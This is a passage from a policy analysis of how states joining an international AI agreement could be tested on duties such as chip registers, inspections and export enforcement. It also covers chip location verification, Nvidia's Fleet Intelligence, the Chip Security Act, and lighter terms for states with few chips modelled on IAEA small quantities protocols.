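An arithmetic mean lets a point gained in one area make up for a point lost in another, which also affects what governments choose to improve. The applicant could raise its mean from 65 to 70 by either perfecting its register (from 80 to 100) or doubling its export score (from 20 to 40), and the register might well be easier. Perfecting the register would raise the geometric mean to about 60, while doubling the export score would raise it to about 67. The minimum stays at 20 until the state improves its export enforcement.

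Averaging is reasonable when one ability can replace another. A state with poor electricity data might find hidden clusters through sales records, for instance, so a strong score for one method can offset a weak score for the other. Averaging can mislead when duties depend on one another. Suppose customs officers stop 80 per cent of smuggled shipments, investigators identify the organisers in 75 per cent of those cases, and prosecutors convict in 20 per cent of the cases they receive. Only 12 per cent of smuggled shipments then lead to a conviction, although the mean of the three rates is 58 per cent.

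Real indices contain such gaps. Switzerland ranks 26th in the Oxford index, scoring 89 for governance but 39 for policy capacity. The 2024 edition averaged its three pillars with equal weight, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The 2025 edition must combine its six pillars differently, because it ranks Switzerland just above India even though Switzerland's unweighted average is 65 and India's is 69.

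For duties that cannot replace one another, the minimum is the best of the three rules, but one mistaken score can fail an applicant. Suppose a state deserves 65 on each of six duties, the pass mark is 60, and assessors' scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The state would pass any one test about 69 per cent of the time, but all six only about 11 per cent of the time. Using the minimum also means assuming that 60 for a chip register is equivalent to 60 for a customs service, which would be hard to establish. An agreement would do better to drop the total, set a separate pass mark for each duty and allow a second attempt.

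### One test for each duty

The tests should use exercises wherever possible, because a law or an organisation chart shows only what a state intends to do. The table sketches one set of tests, based on the duties in the MIRI draft and the four profiles of joining state. The pass marks are illustrative, and a real agreement would need trials to set them.

| Duty and exercise | Frontier developer | Large chip host | Trade and transit hub | State with few chips |
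|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip register:** assessors pick serial numbers from sellers' records, and the authority accounts for each chip | 299 of 299 | 299 of 299 | 299 of 299, including re-exports | 59 of 59, or all chips if there are fewer |
| **Inspection:** assessors name a site without warning and must be inside within 24 hours | Three sites, one state-owned | Three sites, one state-owned | Two sites, one in a port | One site |
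| **Export enforcement:** assessors send mislabelled servers through customs | Stop 6 of 10 | Stop 6 of 10 | Stop 8 of 10 | Trace one suspect shipment for a partner |
| **Complaints:** assessors file a mock complaint | Acknowledge in 36 hours, clarify in five days | Same | Same | Same |
| **Training limits:** assessors hide an oversized run among several accounts in a provider's records | Find it within a week | Find it within a week | Only if it hosts large clusters | Not tested |
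| **Model evaluation:** evaluators repeat a test with a known result | Match the result or explain the difference | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The chip register test uses the same sample sizes as the rack checks. A sample of 299 is enough to detect a 1 per cent gap with 95 per cent confidence, and a sample of 59 is enough for a 5 per cent gap. Drawing the serial numbers from sellers' records also tests for chips missing from the register.

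Customs exercises give less certain results. A service that stops eight of ten test shipments might have a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Assessors could narrow that range by repeating the exercise over several years. A few senior officials would also need to know about it in advance, so that nobody prosecutes the driver.

The mock complaint is probably the cheapest test and should apply equally to every state. It needs no chips or special equipment, and it would quickly show whether anyone in the ministry knows whom to call. A state with few chips could pass it with a competent duty officer and an up-to-date contact list.

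States need a right of reply because even a good state will sometimes fail a test. If half of one per cent of a state's chips are untraceable for innocent reasons, such as lost scrapping certificates, it will fail to trace at least one chip in a sample of 299 about 78 per cent of the time. The state should see the draft findings, have perhaps 30 days to produce missing documents, and be able to ask for a new test by different assessors. If a dispute remains, the report should include the state's answer. Oxford Insights had to replace its 2025 report within about a month because the first version contained incorrect scores and rankings. A similar error could keep an applicant out of the agreement if nobody could challenge it.

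Results should also expire. The IMF's scores are for 2023, and a government can lose capable staff in much less time than has passed since then. Retesting every two years, or sooner after a ministry closes, would catch some of these losses.

### Public ranking or confidential review?

A public ranking puts pressure on governments and lets outsiders look for mistakes. It is also cheap to produce, because researchers can score many countries from published documents without visiting them. But this method favours states that publish a lot. Iida and colleagues ranked China eighth but said its true position was probably higher, because outsiders have limited access to information about its government's work on AI. An agreement that the United States and China would lead could hardly rely on a method that makes China hard to assess.

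The JEE shows how a review with more access can work. Local experts first evaluate their own country, and then a team of outside specialists and representatives of peer countries visits (*Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*). The team can question officials and see records that no index could use. The IAEA's advisory missions on nuclear accounting are another precedent. But voluntary participation leaves gaps, and Haider and colleagues could use JEE scores for only 96 countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also has gaps in its survey of governments' readiness to use AI. *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States because neither took part.

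Confidentiality encourages officials to admit problems, and some findings must stay confidential for security reasons. For example, a public table of which ports stopped the fewest test shipments would show smugglers which ports to use. But members have little reason to trust a favourable review they cannot read, especially if the applicant is allied with a powerful member.

Published scores also invite comparisons their makers did not intend. The JEE is meant to give each country a baseline for measuring its own progress, but according to Haider and colleagues, politicians have used it to compare their countries with neighbours and rivals. Governments could similarly use an AI ranking as an excuse to keep states they disliked out of an agreement.

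A confidential review with a short public result seems the better choice. The inspectorate would publish the tests and pass marks in advance, then report for each duty whether the state had passed, when, and whether it disputed the finding. Other members' technical experts could read the full report, including the number of test shipments stopped, under a duty of secrecy. After a few years, the inspectorate could compare the results with sellers' records and partners' customs data, and drop any test whose results had not predicted in which states chips later went missing.

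## Can verification built into chips replace capacity that a state lacks?

A state that cannot pass a test of its chip register might hope to rely partly on hardware-enabled verification, which means checking compliance through functions in AI chips or devices attached to them. If the chips in a country sent trustworthy reports of where they are and what they are running, the government might need fewer on-site inspectors.

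*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could eventually build. One uses security functions inside the chips, and two use devices outside them. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft's duties start at 16 chips, so its members would need another way to find small clusters.

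### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Ping-based location verification is the hardware method closest to wide use. It narrows down where a chip could be by timing signals between the chip and servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server records how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server, in kilometres, is

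*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A cautious inspector might still use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, in case part of the route uses radio, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

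A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, or 13 at the speed of light. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi proves much less, because the Chinese border is about 140 km away and Guangzhou about 800 km.

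| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Chip replying to a server in Singapore | Chip replying to a server in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia | Northern Vietnam |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | South-East Asia, but not China | Vietnam, its neighbours or southern China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Could be in southern China | Could be in most of China |

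To show that a chip in Hanoi has not crossed the border, its reply would have to reach the server within 1.4 milliseconds. Delays in ordinary equipment could take that long even if the chip and the server were in the same city.

More servers narrow down a chip's location, because the chip has to be within range of every server that receives a timely reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned briefing informed by interviews with seven academics, recommends placing more servers near the borders of restricted countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that a worldwide system needs between 39 and 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Transformer gives a range of 100 to 500, at about $25,000 a year each, and says they could be rolled out within six months. At that price, the servers would cost $2.5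 million to $12.5 million a year, or 2 to 10 per cent of the 2026 budget of the American export enforcement unit.

Even a dense network can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius centred in Singapore would cover more than four times the country's area and include data centres across the strait in Malaysia. A ping can therefore support a claim that a chip has not gone to a distant country, but a registry office cannot use it to identify the building the chip is in.

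Satellite positioning would locate chips more precisely than timing. However, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that timing is harder to fake and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also judged that software alone could verify location fairly cheaply.

The weak point is the key that identifies the chip. CSET compared three places to put the signing function. Software is the cheapest but least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it cannot help with chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware, the built-in code that controls a chip, as a compromise. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat the protection. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their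 prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

### Pings compared with inspectors

The best evidence on whether pings could replace visits is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that the study examined five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

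The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria at the time. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

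This is plausible because once the servers and software are in place, checking one more chip costs almost nothing and the system can repeat the check every day, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site. But a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and running it 10 million times does not show how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise said that location checks could deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know exactly how much.

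CSET also found serious limits. Pings cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip, which matters when a customer abroad rents it. Some chips under export control lack the secure hardware the method needs, and chips can lose their connection even when no one has broken the rules. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

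CSET therefore recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. Comparing the methods by how many diverted chips each finds per dollar also leaves out much of what a visit can achieve. For example, an inspector on site can trace network cables and notice undeclared racks.

### Records signed by the chip

A chip's location doesn't show how it is being used, but the chip could also log traces of the programs it ran and sign the log so that an inspector could detect any changes. The inspector would then compare the log with what the operator had declared. The log could show, for example, that a known chip had been used for a month to answer customers' questions rather than to train a new model.

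Some of the functions that on-chip verification requires are already common because companies use them for cybersecurity. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing protects data while the chip processes it. Baker and colleagues think such functions could eventually verify claims with the smallest margin of error of any verification layer.

Verification functions built into chips are not ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Chips with weak protection might need replacing. The manufacturer would have to build in the functions, the data centre would have to keep them switched on, and the inspectorate would have to analyse the logs. The host government would have little technical work, but it would need the power to make an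 operator hand over the logs.

### Devices outside the chip

Taps and sensors reduce dependence on the chip's manufacturer. A network tap copies the data that chips send to one another, so an analyst can check whether a cluster ran only the declared job. Sensors record physical traces such as power use, which Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training.

Baker and colleagues propose combining the sensors with repeat calculations. Inspectors would rerun selected parts of the declared work on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They would also check that the total declared work matches the amount of computing implied by the site's power use.

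That total would have to be very accurate. At half their peak rate, 1,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If declared jobs accounted for 95 per cent of these operations, the remaining 5 per cent would be 6.4 × 10²², more than six times the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires advance approval. An agreement with a threshold that low would need either extremely accurate sensors or another way to rule out hidden training.

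Inspectors could fit some of these devices to existing chips of any make, and both sides could examine the designs before installation. The strongest versions of the network tap would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Engineers still have to find or develop suitable taps and sensors, design tamper-proof enclosures, and build the trusted clusters. Every site would then need technicians to install and maintain the equipment.

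Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both on-chip and off-chip verification until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. A state that wants to join soon would therefore do better to pass laws protecting whistleblowers than to wait for better chips.

### Chips that enforce a limit

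A chip could also require a valid licence to run, or stop after an agreed amount of work. This would prevent a violation instead of providing evidence of one. It is the least mature method, but it has some political support. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. Under the bill, a chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

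Whoever issues the licences would have power over every data centre that needs them. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The effect of a lost connection also depends on the chips' default setting. If five states hold keys and the chips stop unless three of them renew the licence each month, a failed connection could shut down a country's data centres without anybody deciding to. If the chips keep running until three states vote to stop them, the same failure wouldn't shut them down, but a cheating state might block the order from reaching its chips. Countries with unreliable internet connections would be most at risk under the first arrangement.

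| Method | What it can show | Maturity | Who must operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Company tools in use; not yet tested in a treaty | Manufacturer or inspectorate runs the servers; data centre keeps chips online |
| Signed records | Which programs a known chip ran | Basic functions common; secure treaty version still in development | Manufacturer builds them in; inspectorate reads the logs |
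| Taps and sensors | Whether declared work explains a site's data traffic and power use | Experiments and designs | Technicians on site; inspectorate with a trusted cluster |
| Operating limits | Little, though they can block unlicensed use | Proposals | Whoever holds the licence keys |

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The United States may soon require some form of location check as a condition of exporting chips. By 9 December 2026, the House of Representatives had included the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, in its final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

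The Act leaves much to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. Pings, periodic on-site audits or company statements could satisfy the rule, but only pings and audits would currently meet CSET's criteria. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a dishonest operator might have time to prepare.

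The industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked for comment. Nvidia already offers a tool that does part of what the requirements call for, so "infeasible" is hard to accept for its newer chips, though "untested" is fairer.

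That tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional service. Before its release, TechInformed described it as software that customers install to collect data from their chips and time communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Cost should not be much of an obstacle, since the software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

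The tool's limited coverage is the bigger problem. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is only about a fifth of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in two years. The company has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to or what happens to a provider that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the older H100.

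### How much work would this save?

Routine quarterly inspections of 59 racks at each of five sites take two inspectors about 80 working days each per year. If pings showed that the declared chips had stayed in the area, one visit a year to each site might be enough. That would save the inspectors 120 working days between them, or a little more than half of one full-time post, which is modest for a registry office with about a dozen staff.

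A country with 100 such sites would see a much larger reduction, from 15 inspectors to about four. Verification built into chips therefore reduces staffing needs most for countries with many sites, which can usually afford inspectors anyway.

Pings also create new work, because somebody has to investigate missing replies. In the earlier example of a chip balance, operators counted 18,650 chips and 150 were missing. If every chip had location software and 2 per cent of the chips still in place were offline on a given day, officials would see 523 chips failing to reply, of which only 150 would be missing. Whole racks tend to lose their connection together, so a few phone calls might explain most of the other 373. But when an operator's explanation is unconvincing, an inspector needs the legal right to enter the building, and if the chips are gone, the state needs investigators and prosecutors.

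Location pings can show that a chip is in the wrong country. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes them as a source of leads for investigators, but a customs service that does not act on leads gains nothing from receiving more of them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asked, in relation to the Chip Security Act, whether technical controls inside chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. The need for someone to act on leads is a good reason to think they cannot.

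Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* goes further and argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Its better argument is that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Only the cloud provider's customer records could show which it was doing.

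Location checks also do not cover every chip. A firmware update might add them to some chips already in use, but others lack the necessary secure hardware. Nvidia's tool does not cover Huawei's chips, so a country with both would need a second system for Huawei's, or inspectors to count them. Smuggled chips that never connected to a location service would not trigger an alarm.

Hardware could do more to help a weak administration prove that it keeps its promises. Other members may doubt a chip register compiled by a small ministry with few trained staff. If the inspectorate ran its own servers, it could check the approximate location of the declared chips without relying on the ministry's word. An honest government with poor records would then have better evidence if another member accused it of diverting chips. It would still have to show that nobody had hidden other chips on its territory.

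### Dependence on the supplier

A ministry that relied on Fleet Intelligence would depend on Nvidia's software and servers. It could lose access if the company changed its policy or the US government ordered it to stop. Washington's temporary ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models showed that this risk is real.

The host government might not receive the data. Under the plan Nvidia announced, operators receive the location records and BIS can conduct audits. Malaysia, which has asked Washington for a list of chip importers, would not automatically receive any data from a tool running in its own data centres. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, stresses that the Act does not permit government surveillance and that companies already collect more sensitive data. That may reassure customers, but it does not give the host state a right to the records. Malaysia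 could create that right by requiring operators to send its trade ministry the reports they prepare for American auditors.

China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which Nvidia denies having, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The United States would have similar reasons to distrust reports from Huawei's chips. Inspecting the hardware would not easily show whether it can be trusted. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

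R Street Institute warns that location software could weaken security by adding a communication path to the protected part of the chip and by making the server network a target for attackers. Its claim that this would defeat the purpose of the protected area seems too strong, because proving a chip's identity to outsiders is already one of the area's functions, and software experts told Reuters that location checks are possible without compromising a chip's security. But any new code can contain mistakes, and a fault in software that every member had to install would affect all of them at once.

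An agreement could reduce these dangers by letting outside experts examine the software and having the inspectorate run the timing servers. Members could host some of the servers. A server would cost about $25,000 a year, less than a third of the $80,000 that the earlier budget allowed for one evaluator on local wages. The manufacturer would still have to make its chips reply to the inspectorate's servers, so the agreement should make that a condition of selling AI chips to any member.

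## Could states with few AI chips join on lighter terms?

Location software saves little work for a country with one or two small data centres, and many countries have none. An agreement could require less of these countries. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, have offered lighter terms since 1974 through a small quantities protocol that eligible states add to an ordinary safeguards agreement. In mid-2025, 99 states, about half of those with safeguards agreements, had such a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

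### What the first protocols left out

The limits come from paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for safeguards agreements, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

| Material | Most a state may hold |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together | 1 kg, after weighting the uranium by its enrichment |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium enriched above 0.5 per cent | 10 tonnes |
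| Depleted uranium enriched to 0.5 per cent or less | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The weighting converts uranium of different enrichments to a common unit, as the H100-equivalent does for different chips. If *e* is the enrichment written as a fraction, each kilogram of uranium counts as *e* kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment or more, and as 5*e*² kilograms below that. The one-kilogram allowance therefore covers 1.1 kg of bomb-suitable uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 80 kg of typical power-station fuel enriched to 5 per cent. The limit is well below 8 kg, the IAEA's working figure for the plutonium needed for one bomb.

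A state qualified under the standard text of 1974 if it stayed below these limits and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol then suspended most reporting and all inspections, as Mayhew and Pirnavskaia explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*. An ordinary safeguards agreement requires a state to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and inspectors may then visit to check the report. A state with a protocol did not have to submit this report or admit the inspectors.

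The IAEA therefore could not check whether a state qualified for the exemption. It granted a protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility. Afterwards it had to judge the state from news reports, satellite images and information from other governments, without the declarations and inspections that supply most of its evidence in other states.

The agency pointed out these problems in its safeguards report for 2003. Two years later its Board of Governors agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the system, because states could qualify for it too easily and it suspended too much. The board kept the protocols but approved a stricter text, which restored the initial report and the right to inspect. The new text also requires a state to notify the IAEA when it decides to build a nuclear facility, and the protocol stops operating at that point.

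### Why the old exemptions lasted

The board could not rewrite protocols already in force. Each state had to accept the new text in an exchange of letters, and the change became official only when the IAEA received a signed paper original. Some governments had nobody working on safeguards. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with operative protocols had not named a safeguards contact. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia found that progress often depended on a "safeguards champion" who understood the issue and pushed the change through several ministries.

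In April 2022, 26 of the 96 states with operative protocols still had the old text. The IAEA counted 21 in 2023, and by June 2025 there were 13. At the average pace since 2022, about four a year, the last old protocol would be gone around 2028, 23 years after the board decided to replace the old text.

For 2023, the IAEA still drew a conclusion about every state with an old protocol, according to a comparison by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. For 2024, the IAEA reported that it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and that the other 15 all had old protocols. One of the 15 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to sites and information, but this did not make up for the missing basic duties.

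The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a Japanese summary of the IAEA's annual statement, gives the figures for 2025. Of 190 states, 11 received no conclusion because of old protocols, and Iran received only a partial one because inspectors could not check material at sites damaged in the military attacks of June 2025. That leaves 178 states. In June 2026 the European Union (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026) and the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026) again urged the states that still have old protocols to amend them or give them up.

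Withholding conclusions may have helped, but it cannot explain most of the decline, because the number of old protocols had already fallen from 26 to 15 before the IAEA published its first refusals in 2025. Years of letters, meetings and offers of help probably did more. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by stating from the start that any later change to the lighter terms will apply, after a year's notice, to every state that uses them.

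### How Saudi Arabia outgrew its protocol

Saudi Arabia had a protocol based on the old text while it was preparing a nuclear energy programme. In September 2023 its energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference that the kingdom had decided to give up the protocol and was setting up the mechanisms needed for full safeguards. Two months later, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the head of the IAEA said that an Argentine company had almost finished building a research reactor for the kingdom, and that the agency and the kingdom had been discussing the necessary inspections. The protocol ended in the second half of 2024.

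Construction could get this far without breaking any rule because, under the old text, a reactor without fuel did not end the exemption. Under the 2005 text, the protocol would have stopped operating when the kingdom decided to build, leaving the whole construction period to hire staff, write regulations and agree on inspections.

Governments would have much less time with AI chips. At least nine months passed between the Saudi announcement and the end of the protocol. xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. A state could therefore go from almost no chips to hosting a large number before its parliament had debated a registry law.

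### Terms for small holdings

The MIRI draft has no equivalent of the protocol, so a state with three 16-chip clusters would face the same kind of continuous monitoring as the United States. The table shows how a small-holdings arrangement for AI chips could build on the two nuclear texts.

| Term | 1974 protocol | 2005 protocol | AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | None | All nuclear material | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its owner and main users |
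| Inspection | None | The IAEA may inspect | Any site within 24 hours of a request, but no permanent presence |
| End of the exemption | When the state passes a limit or puts nuclear material in a facility | Also when it decides to build a nuclear facility | Before any project or purchase that would take the state over the limit |
| Changes to the terms | Each state must agree | Each state must agree | Apply to all after a year |

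A state that joined on these terms would renew its register once a year instead of every 90 days, and it would not need to host resident inspectors or cameras. Two or three officials could probably do the work, as long as one of them was available to take the inspectorate's calls.

A state's first declaration matters even if it lists no clusters. The government should explain how it looked for them, for example by asking universities, checking customs entries and going through the electricity company's largest accounts. The search is itself useful preparation. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia note that states preparing an initial nuclear report often learn about activities on their own territory, because ministries have to talk to one another and to companies and research institutes.

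An AI inspectorate could also use chip sellers' records to check which states qualify for the exemption. The IAEA could not do this as easily in 1974, because a state can mine its own uranium. Sellers' records would miss smuggled and resold chips, so the exemption has to come with a right to inspect.

A state should give early notice of a large data centre at the first official step, whether that is a building permit, an application for a grid connection or an order for chips. INFCIRC/153 calls for design information on a new nuclear facility as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, but leaves the exact deadline to separate arrangements with each state. For data centres, the treaty itself should set the deadline, because a delay of a few months could use up the entire construction period.

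The exemption should then end without a vote or an exchange of letters. The MIRI draft already requires approval for each transfer of AI chips, and the inspectorate could use that step to enforce the limit. If a shipment would take a state over the limit, the inspectorate would approve it only once the state had a working registry and had accepted ordinary inspections. The shipment would be held until then, even if that took a year, so the government and the data-centre company would both have a reason to hurry. To keep a powerful member from delaying approval to hold back a competitor, the inspectorate should have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to list any requirements the state has not met.

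### How many states might qualify?

No public source gives the number of AI chips in every country. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute examined where nine large cloud companies offered AI chips at the end of 2024. They found AI data centres in only 32 countries, *The New York Times* reported in June 2025. If all the others qualified for lighter terms, about 160 of the UN's 193 members could join on those terms.

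That is probably too many. The count leaves out chips that belong to universities, armies and smaller cloud companies, and it is almost two years old in an industry that builds quickly. Some of the 32 may have only one small site, though, which would push the number back up. Between 100 and 150 seems a fair guess for a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but a proper count could easily change that.

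The chips themselves are much more concentrated. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so these shares are approximate. But if the remaining tenth is even roughly right for all other states combined, an inspectorate that divided its effort equally among members would spend most of it in places with very little to inspect.

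### Testing a limit of 1,000

If 100 states joined on the lighter terms and each held 1,000 H100-equivalents, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be outside routine inspection. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly two million that China has, as implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

Most of these states would have far fewer than 1,000 AI chips at first. For example, if 60 hypothetical states had none, 30 had 50 each and ten had 500 each, the total would be 6,500. However, an exemption gives companies a reason to place more chips in these states, up to the limit.

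What a single state could do with its allowance is a bigger concern. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one H100-equivalent performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A cluster of *N* H100-equivalents therefore reaches a training ceiling of *C* operations in

*t* = *C* / (8.6 × 10¹⁹ × *N*) days.

The table applies this to the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. It also gives the chance that one unannounced visit, at a random time of the year, happens during the run.

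| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to reach the ceiling | Chance that one visit a year falls during the run | Total if 100 states held as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 100 per cent | 1,600 |
| 100 | 116 days | 32 per cent | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 per cent | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 0.3 per cent | 1,000,000 |

A national limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents is too loose for that ceiling if a state may put all its chips in one cluster. A second limit of 100 H100-equivalents per cluster would help. A country with ten small university clusters could then keep the lighter terms, while a country with a single cluster of 1,000 would accept ordinary monitoring at that site.

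Making three random visits a year instead of one would raise the chance of arriving during a 116-day run from 32 to about 69 per cent. This would take few inspectors. A thousand H100s fill about 31 racks of 32 chips each, and two inspectors could check every chip in two working days. For 100 states, three visits each would take a pair of inspectors 600 working days a year. Even if travel tripled the time, eight or nine pairs could do it. The lighter terms would therefore save the joining state a good deal of administration while still letting inspectors check its chips.

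The right limit depends on the agreement's ceiling. If members settled for a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach it. One visit a year would then be enough, and the separate limit for each cluster would be unnecessary.

A company could still place 1,000 chips in each of ten friendly states and use them for one job. The states' declarations would reveal the connection only if they named the chips' owners and main users. With those names, the inspectorate could add up each company's chips across all the states on lighter terms and apply ordinary monitoring once the total passed the limit for one state.

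For some of its members, the IAEA uses a finer method than a fixed limit. It estimates how long every possible route to bomb material would take each state. It classes these routes as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more), and checks the shorter ones more often. By June 2025 it had applied the latest version of the method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. All 45 had accepted additional protocols and received the IAEA's most favourable conclusion, so the agency has mostly tried the method in states it already knows a lot about.

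An AI inspectorate could rank states by how soon they could reach the training ceiling, but its categories would need to cover much shorter periods, because every declared cluster would count as near term on the nuclear scale.

### Why chips are not like uranium

The IAEA has been able to keep its limits unchanged because a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1972. A limit on chips would become outdated quickly, even if counted in H100-equivalents, which correct for faster chips but not for better training methods. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, 1,000 H100-equivalents could do after two years what takes 8,000 today, and a limit of 1,000 would have to fall to 125 to stay equally strict.

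The rate may change, so a yearly review would be safer than an automatic formula. If the limit falls, a state could lose its lighter terms without buying another chip. It should get at least a year to prepare, so the inspectorate has to set the limit low enough to allow for progress during that time.

Faster chips can also take a state over the limit without any construction. Sixty servers with eight H100 chips each count as 480 H100-equivalents. Replacing them with sixty B200 servers, at Parshall's estimate of 18 H100-equivalents each, raises the total to 1,080 in the same room. A rule copied from the 2005 protocol would miss this because it depends on a decision to build, so the duty to give notice has to cover purchases as well.

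Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In Iran, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at sites that may have belonged to a programme that ran from 1989 to 2003. A room that held a training cluster has no comparable residue once the servers are gone. Inspectors who arrive after that would have to rely on documents, so operators in states on lighter terms should keep their electricity bills and records of large computing jobs. INFCIRC/153 requires operators to keep nuclear records for at least five years, which seems a reasonable period for these too.

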